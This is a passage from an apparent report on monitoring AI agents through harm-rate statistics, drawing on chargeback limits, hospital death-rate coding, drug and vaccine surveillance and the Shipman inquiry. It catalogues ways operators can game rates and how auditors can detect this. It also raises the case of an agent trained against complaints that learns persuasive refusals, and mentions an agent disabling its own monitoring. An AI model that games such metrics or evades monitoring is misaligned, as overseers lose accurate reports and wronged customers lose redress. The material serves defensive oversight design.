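Here the threshold detected the problem, but the company responsible for acting on it would have lost income by doing so. An AI supplier would face the same conflict if it had to suspend its largest customer's agent whenever complaints passed a limit. Someone with no stake in the revenue has to be able to enforce the response, since better statistics would not resolve the conflict.

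### Five ways to change a rate without reducing harm

An operator can change a rate's numerator or denominator, the unit it applies to, the timing, or the definition of the outcome. The AI examples in the table are inferred from other fields and are not documented cases.

| What changes | Example from payments or medicine | Plausible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | A merchant discourages or defeats valid disputes | An agent talks wronged customers out of appealing |
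| Denominator | A merchant adds sham purchases | An operator counts trivial requests as decisions |
| Unit | A merchant spreads sales over many accounts | An operator runs one agent under several names |
| Timing | A merchant moves sales to new accounts with no history | An operator calls each update a new agent and restarts its chart |
| Definition | Hospitals code more dying patients as palliative | An operator records wrongful denials as customer mistakes |

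A merchant can lower its dispute rate by reducing the numerator, the number of disputes counted against it. The FTC alleged that I Works threatened to blacklist customers who sought chargebacks, Courthouse News reported. It also alleged that Chargebacks911 contested disputes with screenshots of web pages the customers had never seen, and sometimes added missing disclosures to the images. Some methods are legitimate. Visa leaves out certain disputes that a merchant settles early, which encourages quick refunds. But a dishonest merchant could refund everyone who complains and keep the money of everyone who doesn't notice the charge.

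An operator can dilute an error rate by adding harmless cases to the denominator. If the refund agent wrongly denies 120 of 5,000 claims, its rate is 2.4%. Counting 1,000 questions about delivery dates as decisions would bring the rate back to 2.0%, even though the same 120 customers would be wrongly denied refunds.

**Unit.** Suppose the retailer runs the agent under ten brand names, each with 500 claims a day. If the rate rises to 2.4% at every brand, the first CUSUM chart from Section 4 would take about 20 days on average to raise an alarm for any given brand. The same chart run on all ten brands' combined claims would take five days.

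Combining figures from different businesses can also hide a problem. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the payment company Paddle processed sales for thousands of software sellers through its own accounts, which made it harder for banks and card networks to identify sellers with high chargeback rates. Paddle settled for $5 million. An AI company that reported a single complaint rate for all its business customers could hide a harmful deployment in the same way, even unintentionally.

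Visa's older programme divided each month's chargebacks by the previous month's sales, which roughly allowed for the delay before customers dispute a charge. If disputes arrive a month after the sale and a network divides them by the current month's sales, a merchant whose sales double every month will show half its true rate. A fast-growing AI service could also look safer than it is if incidents are reported late and divided by current usage.

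Restarting a chart is even simpler. The retailer's CUSUM takes 29 days on average to raise an alarm after a rise to 2.1%, so restarting it with every fortnightly update would usually erase the evidence before the alarm.

Canada began publishing adjusted hospital death rates in 2007. The measure divides the number of deaths by the number expected from patients' risks and multiplies by 100. It leaves out patients coded as receiving palliative care, which relieves symptoms rather than treating the disease. Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths, exactly as expected, and recodes ten of the patients who died as palliative, each of whom had a 40% predicted risk of death. This removes ten actual deaths but only four expected ones, so the ratio falls from 100 to 90/96 × 100, or about 94, even though just as many patients died.

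Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox (2012), in *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, examined about 12.6 million hospital discharges. The adjusted death rate was almost 9 points lower in 2008–10 than in 2004–06, while an adjusted index of palliative coding rose by nearly half. When the researchers put palliative patients back into the calculation under various assumptions, the fall was at most about 6 points, and in some versions the death rate rose slightly. Coding therefore probably explains part of the improvement. The study can't establish whether hospitals recoded patients to look better or began recording palliative care more carefully.

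### Checks on the figures

Adding up totals across linked accounts counters load balancing. In the online shop example, the two accounts together have 1,600 disputes and a rate of 2.0%, so the combined business exceeds the limit. Finding the links is the difficult part. Apex allegedly used different companies and signatories, but the money went to one bank account. For AI systems, an auditor could group deployments by operator, underlying model and shared instructions instead of by product name.

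Visa's limits for merchants' banks also help, because moving sales between accounts at one bank does not change the bank's total. But a bad merchant can have little effect on a large bank's rate. If a bank handles 10 million transactions with a rate of 0.40%, adding the shop raises its rate only to 0.41%.

Dilution lowers a ratio but leaves the count unchanged, so an auditor should look at both. With 26,667 sham sales, the shop would still report 1,600 disputes, along with a suspicious number of very small purchases. A count can also rise without misconduct, since an honest business that doubles its sales should expect twice as many disputes. The auditor can compare more fairly by calculating the rate for ordinary sales alone.

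Figures that come from outside the operator are harder to manipulate. A merchant can't simply leave a chargeback out of its records, because the customer's bank starts the process. That may be why the alleged schemes relied on shell companies and gift cards. Most AI operators can manipulate their figures more easily, because complaints go to them first. Regulators could compare an operator's figures with court claims, payment disputes or a survey of affected people. Legal duties to report incidents, covered in Section 10, are a weaker safeguard if the operator decides what to report.

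Random audits can expose both false records and convenient definitions. If 5% of the refund agent's decisions are mislabelled, an auditor who re-examines 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 0.5% are mislabelled, the auditor needs about 600 for the same chance. The auditor must draw the sample from all the system's decisions, because an operator that supplies its own list can leave out the bad cases.

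### Bunching just below the limit

An unusual number of results just below a published threshold suggests that some operators are aiming for it. Suppose a regulator finds that 62 operators report rates between 1.4% and 1.5%, while only 18 report rates between 1.5% and 1.6%. If the rates followed a smooth curve, the two groups should be about equal, with 40 in each. For 80 operators, chance gives each group a standard deviation of

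$$\sqrt{80 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 4.5,$$

so the excess of 22 is almost five standard deviations.

This is strong evidence that operators are responding to the limit, but not that they are cheating, since some may have improved their service just enough to pass. The test also cannot show which of the 62 would otherwise have been above the limit, so it is best used to choose a group for closer audits.

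Visa's change in April 2026 could be a more informative test. If merchants that used to report just under 2.2% now report just under 1.5%, they are probably managing their rates in some way. Fewer disputes on steady sales would suggest real improvement, whereas steady disputes and a sudden increase in small sales would suggest dilution.

### Figures that vary too little

An operator that invents or adjusts its figures may make them too regular. The refund agent's daily count of wrongful denials should average 100 with a standard deviation of about ten. Suppose the retailer reports 90 days of figures with the right average but only half the variance expected by chance, a standard deviation of about seven. No single day would look odd or exceed an upper alarm limit.

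For independent decisions, the test compares the variance of the reported rates, $s^2$, with the variance expected from chance, $\sigma^2$:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{\sigma^2} = 89 \times 0.5 = 44.5.$$

In an honest record this statistic would average 89. A value of 44.5 or less has a probability of about one in 47,000 under the chi-squared distribution with 89 degrees of freedom. Over only ten days, chance produces half the expected variance or less about one time in eight.

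Real claims come in clusters, so the rate usually varies more than this formula predicts. That makes a record this smooth even harder to explain by chance.

Low variation can also have an innocent explanation. If the retailer's dashboard reports the average of each day and the day before, it will halve the variance. A review team that has time to confirm only about 100 errors a day will also make the daily count vary less. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw records before accusing anyone. The test will also miss an operator who subtracts 20 wrongful denials from every day's count, because this leaves the variation unchanged.

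Bernard Madoff's investment fraud is a well-known example of figures that were too smooth. Madoff paid earlier investors with later investors' money and reported profits from trades that had not taken place. Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, studied a fund that had placed its clients' money with him. The fund reported average returns of about 10.6% a year, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, roughly a sixth of the stock market's.

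Madoff claimed to use options to limit both gains and losses, so his returns should have been somewhat smooth. Bernard and Boyle calculated what such a strategy could have earned and found that his reported returns were far outside the plausible range. Any smoothness test needs a similar calculation of how much variation an honest process would produce.

The financial analyst Harry Markopolos began warning the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about Madoff in 2000, but the fraud did not collapse until 2008. A 2009 report by the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints and had never verified Madoff's trades with an independent party. The suspicious returns justified an investigation, but the SEC needed outside records to determine whether Madoff was committing fraud.

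### Late labels and opponents who adapt

Fraud detection has two further difficulties that AI monitoring is likely to share. Many labels arrive late, because a cardholder may not notice a false charge for weeks, and the early labels are unrepresentative. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) points out that investigators can check only a few alerts a day, so the early labels come from transactions the system already considered suspicious. Most other labels come later, from customers' complaints. In the study, training one model on each kind of label and combining their scores produced more accurate alerts than training a single model on all the labels.

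The refund retailer would have the same problem if staff re-examined only suspicious denials, because the early figures would cover only faults the retailer already knew how to recognise. Re-examining a small random sample of claims just as promptly would give an early estimate for all claims, including those nobody suspects.

Opponents also adapt. Bolton and Hand (2002) note in *Statistical Fraud Detection* that criminals change their methods once they learn that a detection method exists. But new criminals keep arriving, and many don't know which methods investigators can already detect, so the old checks remain useful. For example, the FTC alleged load balancing in June 2026, some sixteen years after I Works allegedly used it. It accused the companies behind Wisey and other subscription products of repeatedly opening new accounts to avoid fraud monitoring. By August, the court had issued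 preliminary injunctions but had not decided the allegations, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Subscription Case Puts Payment Processor Risk in Focus* (2026).

The AI agent could adapt too, not just the operator. If the retailer trains the agent to reduce complaints, the agent could learn to produce the persuasive refusals mentioned in Section 2, even if nobody at the company intends this. The retailer might then sincerely report an improvement. To guard against this, the retailer should keep at least one measure out of the agent's training, such as the error rate in a random sample of claims that staff re-examine whether or not the customer complained.

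## What drug and vaccine safety monitoring has learned

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects and often exclude frail patients, so regulators keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale. They use voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, along with health system records of the people who took the drug. Only the health records provide a denominator for calculating rates, because they include people who had no trouble afterwards. Either source can produce a *signal*, which in this field means a statistical excess that warrants investigation but does not establish a cause.

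### Reports without a denominator

If a database holds 15 reports of nausea after a certain drug, analysts can't calculate a rate from them because the reports don't show how many people took the drug. They instead check whether nausea makes up a larger share of this drug's reports than of other drugs' reports, which is called *disproportionality analysis*. The figures below come from an example in the European Medicines Agency's consultation draft of the *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006).

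| | Reports of nausea | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{15/100}{5{,}000/100{,}000} = \frac{0.15}{0.05} = 3.$$

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set the criteria that most analysts still know: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from what we would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% significance level. The nausea reports have a value of about 21, so they qualify easily. The European agency adopted nearly the same thresholds but acknowledged that they were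 empirical and that no gold standard existed. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* applies the same three criteria, plus a test on a related ratio, to US reports from 2025.

Evans and his co-authors tried the method on the 15 newly marketed British drugs with the most reports. It produced 481 signals for 1996–98. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. The large share of known side effects suggests that the method detects real reactions, but the figures do not show how many it missed. Analysts also had to sort through about 400 other signals to find the 82.

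The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) can't detect an increase in risk that is proportionally the same for every side effect, however many reports are collected. If a drug doubled the risk of every side effect, each would keep its usual share of the reports and every PRR would be 1.

### How reporting distorts the ratio

Many side effects go unreported, but if doctors report only one case in ten for every drug and event, the shares stay the same. The ratio is much more sensitive to anything that makes people more likely to report a particular drug and event together.

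A news story linking the drug in the table to nausea might prompt 15 more patients to report nausea. It would then make up 30 of 115 reports, and the PRR would rise from 3 to 5.2 even though no more patients had fallen ill. Publicity about a different side effect lowers the PRR for nausea. If 100 patients reported a rash after reading about it, nausea would make up only 15 of 200 reports, the PRR would fall to 1.5, and the signal would disappear.

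*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) lists lawsuits, regulatory action and patient support programmes among the other influences on reporting, and notes that several people may report the same case. Hammad, Naylor and their colleagues work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in discouraging false alarms, but their examples are good ones. Reports suggested a link between statins, which lower cholesterol, and the nerve disease ALS, but an investigation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and later studies found no increased risk. Reports also linked a group of diabetes drugs, the SGLT2 inhibitors, to sudden kidney injury. That signal disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with suitable alternative treatments instead of with everything in the database, and later studies suggested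 that the drugs may protect the kidneys.

One drug's reports can also hide another drug's signal, which analysts call *masking*. If a second drug, known for causing nausea, adds 10,000 reports to the database, 6,000 of them about nausea, then nausea makes up 11,000 of the 110,000 reports for all drugs except the one in the table, or 10% instead of 5%. The PRR of the drug in the table drops from 3 to 1.5, although its own reports haven't changed. An analyst who suspects masking can leave out the second drug's reports and recalculate.

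The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* page describes a list of medical events serious enough to deserve special attention regardless of the statistics.

### The same problems in AI incident databases

AI incident databases, such as the OECD's in Section 1, resemble collections of voluntary drug reports, so a regulator could calculate the same ratio from them without knowing how often anyone used the systems. Suppose that disclosures of private data account for 8 of the 40 reports (20%) about one supplier's agents, but only 5% of reports about other systems. The PRR is 4, which would justify asking the supplier for its records.

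Experience with drug safety suggests that the regulator should do little more than ask questions. If a supplier's agents failed more often in every way, its ratio for each kind of failure would look normal. Thousands of reported privacy failures from one famous chatbot could mask those of other systems. A well-publicised lawsuit could produce a cluster of similar reports about one company, and a database built from news stories might count one incident several times. Ranking suppliers by their number of incidents would be even worse, because it would penalise those with the most users and those that make reporting easy.

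Each incident report should identify the version of the system and the date of the incident, so that analysts can merge duplicates and connect failures with updates. Suppliers could also disclose how many decisions each version makes, so that analysts can calculate incident rates. A regulator could keep a list of incident types to review individually, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring, even if only one report arrives.

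Voluntary reports can be valuable when a risk is large and the event is unusual. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, became available in the United States in late 1998. By July 1999, reports suggested that it caused intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recounts that later studies found the risk was more than 20 times the normal level 3 to 14 days after vaccination. But more than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine before its manufacturer withdrew it. Cases like this led US agencies to look for a faster method that used health records.

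### From Wald's test to MaxSPRT

In 1990, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and four health plans founded the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to later diagnoses. It grew to cover more than nine million people at a time. Since 2005 it has routinely monitored new vaccines through rapid cycle analysis, which usually involves testing the accumulated data every week.

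Its researchers began with a sequential test that Abraham Wald had published in 1945. Let $\mu$ be the number of events to expect if the vaccine has no effect, $c$ the number observed, and $r$ a specific increase in risk that the analyst chooses in advance. Wald's test compares how well "no effect" and "$r$ times the risk" explain the data, using the log-likelihood ratio

$$\text{LLR} = (1-r)\,\mu + c \ln r.$$

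A high value favours the increased risk, a low value favours no effect, and anything in between means the analyst should keep collecting data.

The choice of $r$ can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a vaccine raises the risk by 20%, so that 240 events occur where 200 were expected. With $r = 1.2$, the LLR is 3.8, enough to raise an alarm under typical settings. With $r = 2$, it is −33.6, which overwhelmingly supports "no effect", because 240 is much closer to 200 than to 400. Davis, who worked on the system, recalls getting opposite answers about one new childhood vaccine depending on $r$.

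Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, removed the need to choose. The *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, uses whichever increase in risk fits the data best, which is simply $c/\mu$. Putting this in place of $r$ gives

$$\text{LLR} = \mu - c + c \ln\frac{c}{\mu}$$

when $c$ is greater than $\mu$, and zero otherwise. If 4 events were expected and 10 occurred,

$$\text{LLR} = 4 - 10 + 10 \ln 2.5 \approx 3.16.$$

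This counts as an alarm only if the LLR exceeds the *critical value*, which the analyst calculates before monitoring starts. The value is set so that a harmless vaccine's LLR has only a 5% chance of exceeding it during the planned monitoring, whose length, $T$, is measured in expected events. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives a critical value of 3.47 for $T = 10$, so ten events would not be quite enough. An eleventh event would raise the LLR to 4.13 and set off the alarm if it happened before any more were expected.

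This standard is stricter than that of a single test because the data are checked after every event. In a single test planned for that moment, ten or more events would have a probability of only 0.8% if the vaccine were harmless. The resulting guarantee covers only the planned period, unlike the guarantee from the e-processes in Section 4.

In this example, the standard test can raise an alarm after a single event if it occurs before 0.012 events are expected. Few regulators would act on one case, so Kulldorff and Silva require a minimum number of events, which leaves more of the 5% false-alarm probability for later alarms. With a minimum of three, the critical value falls to 3.06, and the ten events now set off an alarm. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, requiring three events raises the chance of detection from 69% to 73% and slightly shortens the average delay.

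The next table, from the same calculations, gives the chance that the standard test detects an increased risk before monitoring ends.

| True risk compared with normal | $T = 10$ | $T = 20$ | $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 28% | 45% | 98% |
| 2 times | 69% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 3 times | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A tripling of risk can be detected easily with few expected events, but detecting a 50% increase requires far more. For a very rare illness, even a national vaccination campaign may not reach 100 expected cases.

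### The record on real vaccines and drugs

The Datalink's best-known success involved MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (varicella) that came into use in 2005. Monitoring showed more seizures than expected, mostly caused by fever and peaking 7 to 10 days after vaccination. The older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine also causes some seizures, but children who received MMRV had about twice the risk of those who received the older vaccine and a separate chickenpox vaccine (ratio 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Further analyses confirmed the difference, and the CDC recommended separate vaccines for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months unless parents preferred the combination. The choice of comparison mattered because comparing MMRV with no vaccine would have mixed the added risk with the risk doctors already accepted from the older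 vaccine.

Monitoring can also provide reassurance. After the meningitis vaccine Menactra was introduced in 2005, voluntary reports described a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. Monitoring through the Datalink found no excess cases, and vaccination continued. This evidence was useful but weak, because few people had received the vaccine by then. Davis acknowledges that only a much larger study could have given a definitive answer.

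Monitoring of Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, indicated a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome soon after its introduction, but the excess did not persist, according to Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Sequential alarms often exaggerate a risk, because they tend to go off when chance has added to any real excess. A product may still carry some risk after its signal fades. In 2021 the FDA required a warning about the syndrome on Shingrix's label, after a separate study of older patients found a small excess.

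The most instructive failure came while the researchers were testing the system on old data. They compared an older whole-cell whooping cough vaccine with a newer acellular one that trials had suggested was safer. Recorded seizures were more common after the newer vaccine, probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the same years. Suppose the true rate fell from 10 to 6 seizures per 100,000 doses, while the share recorded rose from 40% to 80%. The recorded rate would rise from 4 to 4.8, so the safer vaccine would look 20% worse. When the researchers controlled for the trend over time, the newer vaccine had the lower risk, as expected.

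MaxSPRT would not have prevented this. It corrects for repeated looks at the data, but Schuemie and colleagues showed with their negative controls (Section 3) that this correction does not fix a biased baseline.

Researchers have also tested MaxSPRT on drugs with known risks. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) replayed past data from nine US health plans as if it were arriving in real time. The method detected four of five known risks and gave no false signal for two allergy drugs used as negative controls. According to Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the five drugs included the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which can cause heart attacks, and the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, which can destroy muscle tissue.

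Four out of five is encouraging, but the absence of signals for the two controls is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Even a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless drugs would flag neither control one time in four. The signals also took 13 to 39 months to appear. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, which used British records, suggests similar delays. One method could detect rofecoxib's heart risk two years after the drug's launch, and another only after three.

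In a larger replay, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied MaxSPRT to the records of more than 43 million people in South Korea, using only the data that had arrived by the end of each month. The test gave signals for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, from April 2021 and for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, from September 2021, both before the Korean authorities took safety measures. It gave no signal for heart attacks, or for a bowel condition included as a negative control. However, the researchers chose the outcomes after learning which ones regulators had linked to the vaccines. The study therefore shows that the method can detect such risks quickly once someone has decided to look for them.

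### Naming the outcomes first

In live monitoring, researchers have to make that decision without knowing the answer. The Datalink chooses which outcomes to monitor based on earlier trials, voluntary reports and published concerns, and fixes them before testing begins. Anyone who searches thousands of diagnoses afterwards will find some excess by chance. Suling and Pigeot point out that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 side effects contains 225 million drug and side effect pairs. Searching them all is a reasonable way to find pairs to investigate, but any that stand out need testing on other data.

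Davis also warns against letting the list grow. When a signal appears, researchers want to split the data by variables such as ethnicity and existing illness, but adding these makes the weekly files slower and more expensive to produce. The Datalink kept each file to five to ten variables, mostly counts by age and sex, and left detailed questions to separate studies. This resembles the compromise in Section 2 of watching only a few groups until there is a sign of trouble.

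### Late and revised records

Recent health data are always incomplete, because clinics and insurers take time to submit their records. Analysts commonly wait until at least 90% of the data have arrived. Datalink studies have waited 12 weeks, which would be a long time to leave a faulty AI agent running.

The Korean researchers avoided the wait by reducing the expected number to match the incomplete data. If 10 cases of an illness are normal in a month and 60% of diagnoses usually arrive by the month's end, only 6 should have arrived by then. Nine cases would therefore be 50% more than expected, although they would look slightly below normal without the correction. The retailer could adjust for late appeals in the same way, but the caveat in Section 2 about changes in how long customers take would still apply.

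Records can also change after a test has used them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example in which researchers compare the four weeks after vaccination with the following eight. If the vaccine is harmless, each event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the first four weeks. In the example, an alarm goes off when the first four events all fall in that period, which would happen by chance $(1/3)^4$, or 1.2%, of the time. If a corrected record then moves one of those events into the later period, three of the four remain in the first. Three or more would fall there by chance 11% of the time, so the alarm rested on much weaker evidence than it seemed to.

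In their simulations of the Poisson test, which compares observed with expected events as MaxSPRT does above, three wrongly counted events raised the chance of a false alarm from about 5% to 17%. They propose setting a stricter threshold from the start to allow for a certain number of such errors. With an allowance of three, the false-alarm rate stayed at about 5% when three errors occurred, but when none occurred, the test took almost 50% longer to detect a real doubling of the risk.

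For the refund agent, the same problem would arise whenever staff recorded a wrongful denial and later decided that the denial had been correct. A few revisions hardly matter among 700 wrongful denials a week, but they matter a great deal for rare harms, where an alarm may depend on five or ten cases. The retailer could work out how much to allow for such revisions by saving a copy of its figures each week and checking how much they later change.

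### Confirming a signal

After a signal, researchers check for duplicates and coding errors, have doctors review the cases, and then, ideally, run a study with a better comparison. The one Shingrix study that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed did this well. During monthly monitoring, the researchers compared people who received Shingrix with past recipients of an older vaccine. At the end, they compared the Shingrix recipients with people who had visited a doctor for a routine check-up in the same period, and adjusted for many more differences between the groups. Changing the comparison matters because repeating the analysis with a biased baseline will produce the same false excess.

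Such follow-up is less common than it should be. Of the 18 vaccine monitoring studies in the review, published between 2018 and mid-2024, 12 stopped at detection. Pfizer employees wrote the review, and the company, which makes vaccines, benefits if people treat unconfirmed signals with caution, but a simple count of published studies leaves little room for bias. The count may understate follow-up, since other researchers could have followed up some signals in separate papers.

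An AI operator can often confirm a signal faster than a vaccine researcher, by running the old and new versions of its agent on the same cases, as in Section 6. Staff should judge the differences without knowing which version made which decision. In the meantime, the operator can respond quickly with one of the milder measures from Section 5, as long as nobody treats the signal as proof of what went wrong.

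### Where the analogy fails

Vaccines are unusually easy to monitor. A person receives one on a known day, most serious reactions follow within weeks, and millions of people may be vaccinated in a few months. A refund decision is similar in these respects. Gandhi and colleagues found no study that had used rapid cycle analysis for any other kind of medicine, and they suggest that it is poorly suited to harms that take months or years to develop. An AI companion that gradually makes a user more isolated is more like a drug taken for years, and the vaccine record gives little reason to expect an alarm to catch such harm quickly.

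The calculations also treat patients as independent, which is more reasonable for seizures than for the clustered AI agent errors discussed in Section 5. When errors cluster, the critical values above are too low.

A more basic difference is that an approved drug stays the same, so ten years of records all concern one product, whereas an AI agent may get a new model, instructions or tools every fortnight. The nearest medical equivalent is the influenza vaccine, which manufacturers reformulate for each season. Researchers who monitored Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2017–18 vaccine treated that vaccine as a new product and used the five previous seasons as the baseline.

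An operator could treat each version of its agent in the same way, but might not have enough data. The refund agent makes 70,000 decisions in the fortnight between versions, so a harm that normally follows one decision in 10,000 would be expected only 7 times per version. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, MaxSPRT would then have roughly an even chance, or slightly better, of detecting a doubling of the harm's rate before the next version arrived.

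Combining all versions in one test creates a different problem, because MaxSPRT assumes that any extra risk was present from the start. Suppose 50 harmful events were expected and 50 occurred before an update doubled the risk. With $T = 100$, the test needs about 26 more expected events to raise an alarm, compared with an average of about 9 if the risk had been double from the start, because the old versions' normal results dilute the new version's excess. A CUSUM does not have this weakness, since its sum cannot fall below zero. An operator could therefore run a new MaxSPRT for each major version, to check whether it was harmful from its release, and a single CUSUM that continues through every update.

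## Death-rate monitoring and the detection of deliberate harm

Vaccine monitoring is a poor guide to monitoring an agent that tries to avoid detection. Death rates among doctors' patients provide a harder test, because a doctor who harms patients can try to hide it. Harold Shipman, the English family doctor mentioned in Section 5, murdered patients between 1975 and 1998, and for most of that time nobody suspected him.

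Each death looked ordinary. Spiegelhalter and Best describe an 81-year-old woman with a bad chest whom Shipman visited in January 1986. Relatives found her dead on the sofa that afternoon. Sixteen years later, a public inquiry concluded that he had killed her, almost certainly with an injection of diamorphine, a strong opioid. Anyone reviewing only her death would have seen an elderly patient who had died in winter during an illness her doctor was treating.

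### When a chart could have caught Shipman

According to Spiegelhalter and Best, a sequential test adjusted for patients' risks could in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, about 13 years before his arrest. By then he had killed 64 people. Nobody could have run the test at the time, because data on death rates among family doctors' patients did not exist.

Usable records began only in 1993. In *Witness Statement of Edile Mohammed Nur Murdoch*, written for the Thirlwall Inquiry into events at an English hospital, Murdoch (2024) estimates that a chart based on these records would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. Murdoch adds that the signal alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer.

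In 2001 Richard Baker made a narrower count, comparing the death certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or at his practice with those signed by other local doctors. Among patients over 64, Baker found an excess of 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed. But Baker already knew which doctor to examine, and finding one murderer among 27,000 doctors is a different problem.

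### Thirty-two other doctors

The Shipman Inquiry asked Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London whether routine monitoring of death rates could work. In *Following Shipman* (2003), they used cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts to monitor yearly deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjusting for patients' ages, so they corrected for overdispersion.

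According to Thomas's *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, in the early 1990s Shipman had around ten more patient deaths a year than expected. The standard deviation was about six deaths a year, so this was 1.7 standard deviations above the expected number. By 1998 he had nearly 40 more than expected, or 6.6 standard deviations.

A chart designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. Its calculated detection rate for doctors with such a rise was 97%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Shipman was not the most extreme of the 33, although he murdered at least 142 people during the study period.

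A stricter chart, designed for a rise of four standard deviations, flagged only Shipman and 11 others. The Inquiry referred those 11 for investigation, and investigators found no cause for concern about any of them. The stricter chart spared 21 doctors from suspicion, but it also allowed more murders to go undetected. With the usual allowance of half the target shift, its sum would tend to climb only when a doctor had more than about 12 excess deaths a year, so Shipman's ten a year in the early 1990s would usually have left it near zero.

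Five of the 11 doctors worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) found that each had between 16 and 29 more deaths than expected in the year of the alarm, given their patients' ages and sexes. The likely explanation was that these doctors had many patients in nursing homes. More than a third of their deceased patients had died in nursing homes or private hospitals, compared with 22% across the county, and the doctors with the largest shares of such deaths had the highest death rates. An innocent doctor with many nursing-home patients can therefore have more excess deaths than a doctor who murders ten people a year.

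Two experienced family doctors also read the notes of 153 patients whose death certificates the five had signed. In 114 cases, at least one reviewer would have signed the certificate too. In the other 39, a quarter of the total, neither was sure, mainly because the records contained too little information.

This is reassuring about the five doctors, but it doesn't rule out wrongdoing. The reviewers knew whom they were investigating, had no comparison group, and relied largely on the doctors' own notes. Shipman falsified some of his patients' records, so a similar review might have cleared him of many murders. Billett and colleagues also point out that care in nursing homes can be poor, so a high death rate may be unacceptable even if nursing homes account for it.

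### A simulated murderer

In 2004 patients began to register with practices instead of individual doctors, so analysts could no longer calculate a death rate for each doctor. The standard deviation was about 13 deaths a year for a practice, compared with six for a single doctor. In simulations, the chance of detecting, within seven years, a doctor who murdered ten patients a year fell from 82–97% with doctor-level data to 41–75% with practice-level data, depending on the threshold.

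Seven years is also too long to wait if doctors move between practices. In 2008 a Scottish team found that about 40% of practices had gained or lost at least one partner in the previous three years. A murderer who knew about the monitoring could move to avoid detection, as Shipman seems to have done in the early 1990s after someone nearly caught him. The team therefore tested what monitoring could achieve in three years.

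They simulated 75 practices of 5,400 patients each. The practices' underlying death rates varied as much as those of real Scottish practices did after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. They drew at random whether each patient died that year, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then added five or ten murders a year to one practice and checked whether three kinds of control chart would detect them.

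In the table, the lower figure in each range is for a murderer in a practice whose other patients had a fairly low death rate, and the higher figure is for one in a practice where that rate was fairly high. "At home" means the chart counted only deaths outside hospitals and other institutions. The last column shows how many of 998 real practices the same chart flagged.

| Chart | Detects 10 murders a year at home | Detects 5 a year at home | Detects 10 a year among all deaths | Real practices flagged |
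|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, 95% limits | 82–100% | 8–93% | 9–92% | 3% |
| Shewhart, 99.9% limits | 23–98% | 0.4–55% | 0.2–50% | 0.2% |
| CUSUM, least sensitive | 85–99% | 25–88% | 42–92% | 15% |
| CUSUM, most sensitive | 95–100% | 44–96% | 53–95% | 28% |
| EWMA, stricter limits | 54–58% | 22–46% | 10–25% | 21% |

Counting only deaths at home made murders much easier to detect. A practice of this size has about 59 deaths a year, of which about 16 happen outside institutions. Chance alone gives these counts standard deviations of about eight and four. Ten murders in a year would therefore raise the count of all deaths by only 1.3 standard deviations, but the count of deaths at home by 2.5. The narrower count works only if the murderer kills at home, as Shipman usually did.

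The CUSUM charts were the most sensitive, but they reliably detected more than half of the murderers only when each committed ten murders a year. They also flagged 15% to 28% of real practices, probably because a CUSUM adds up any lasting difference from the average, including one caused by a nearby hospice.

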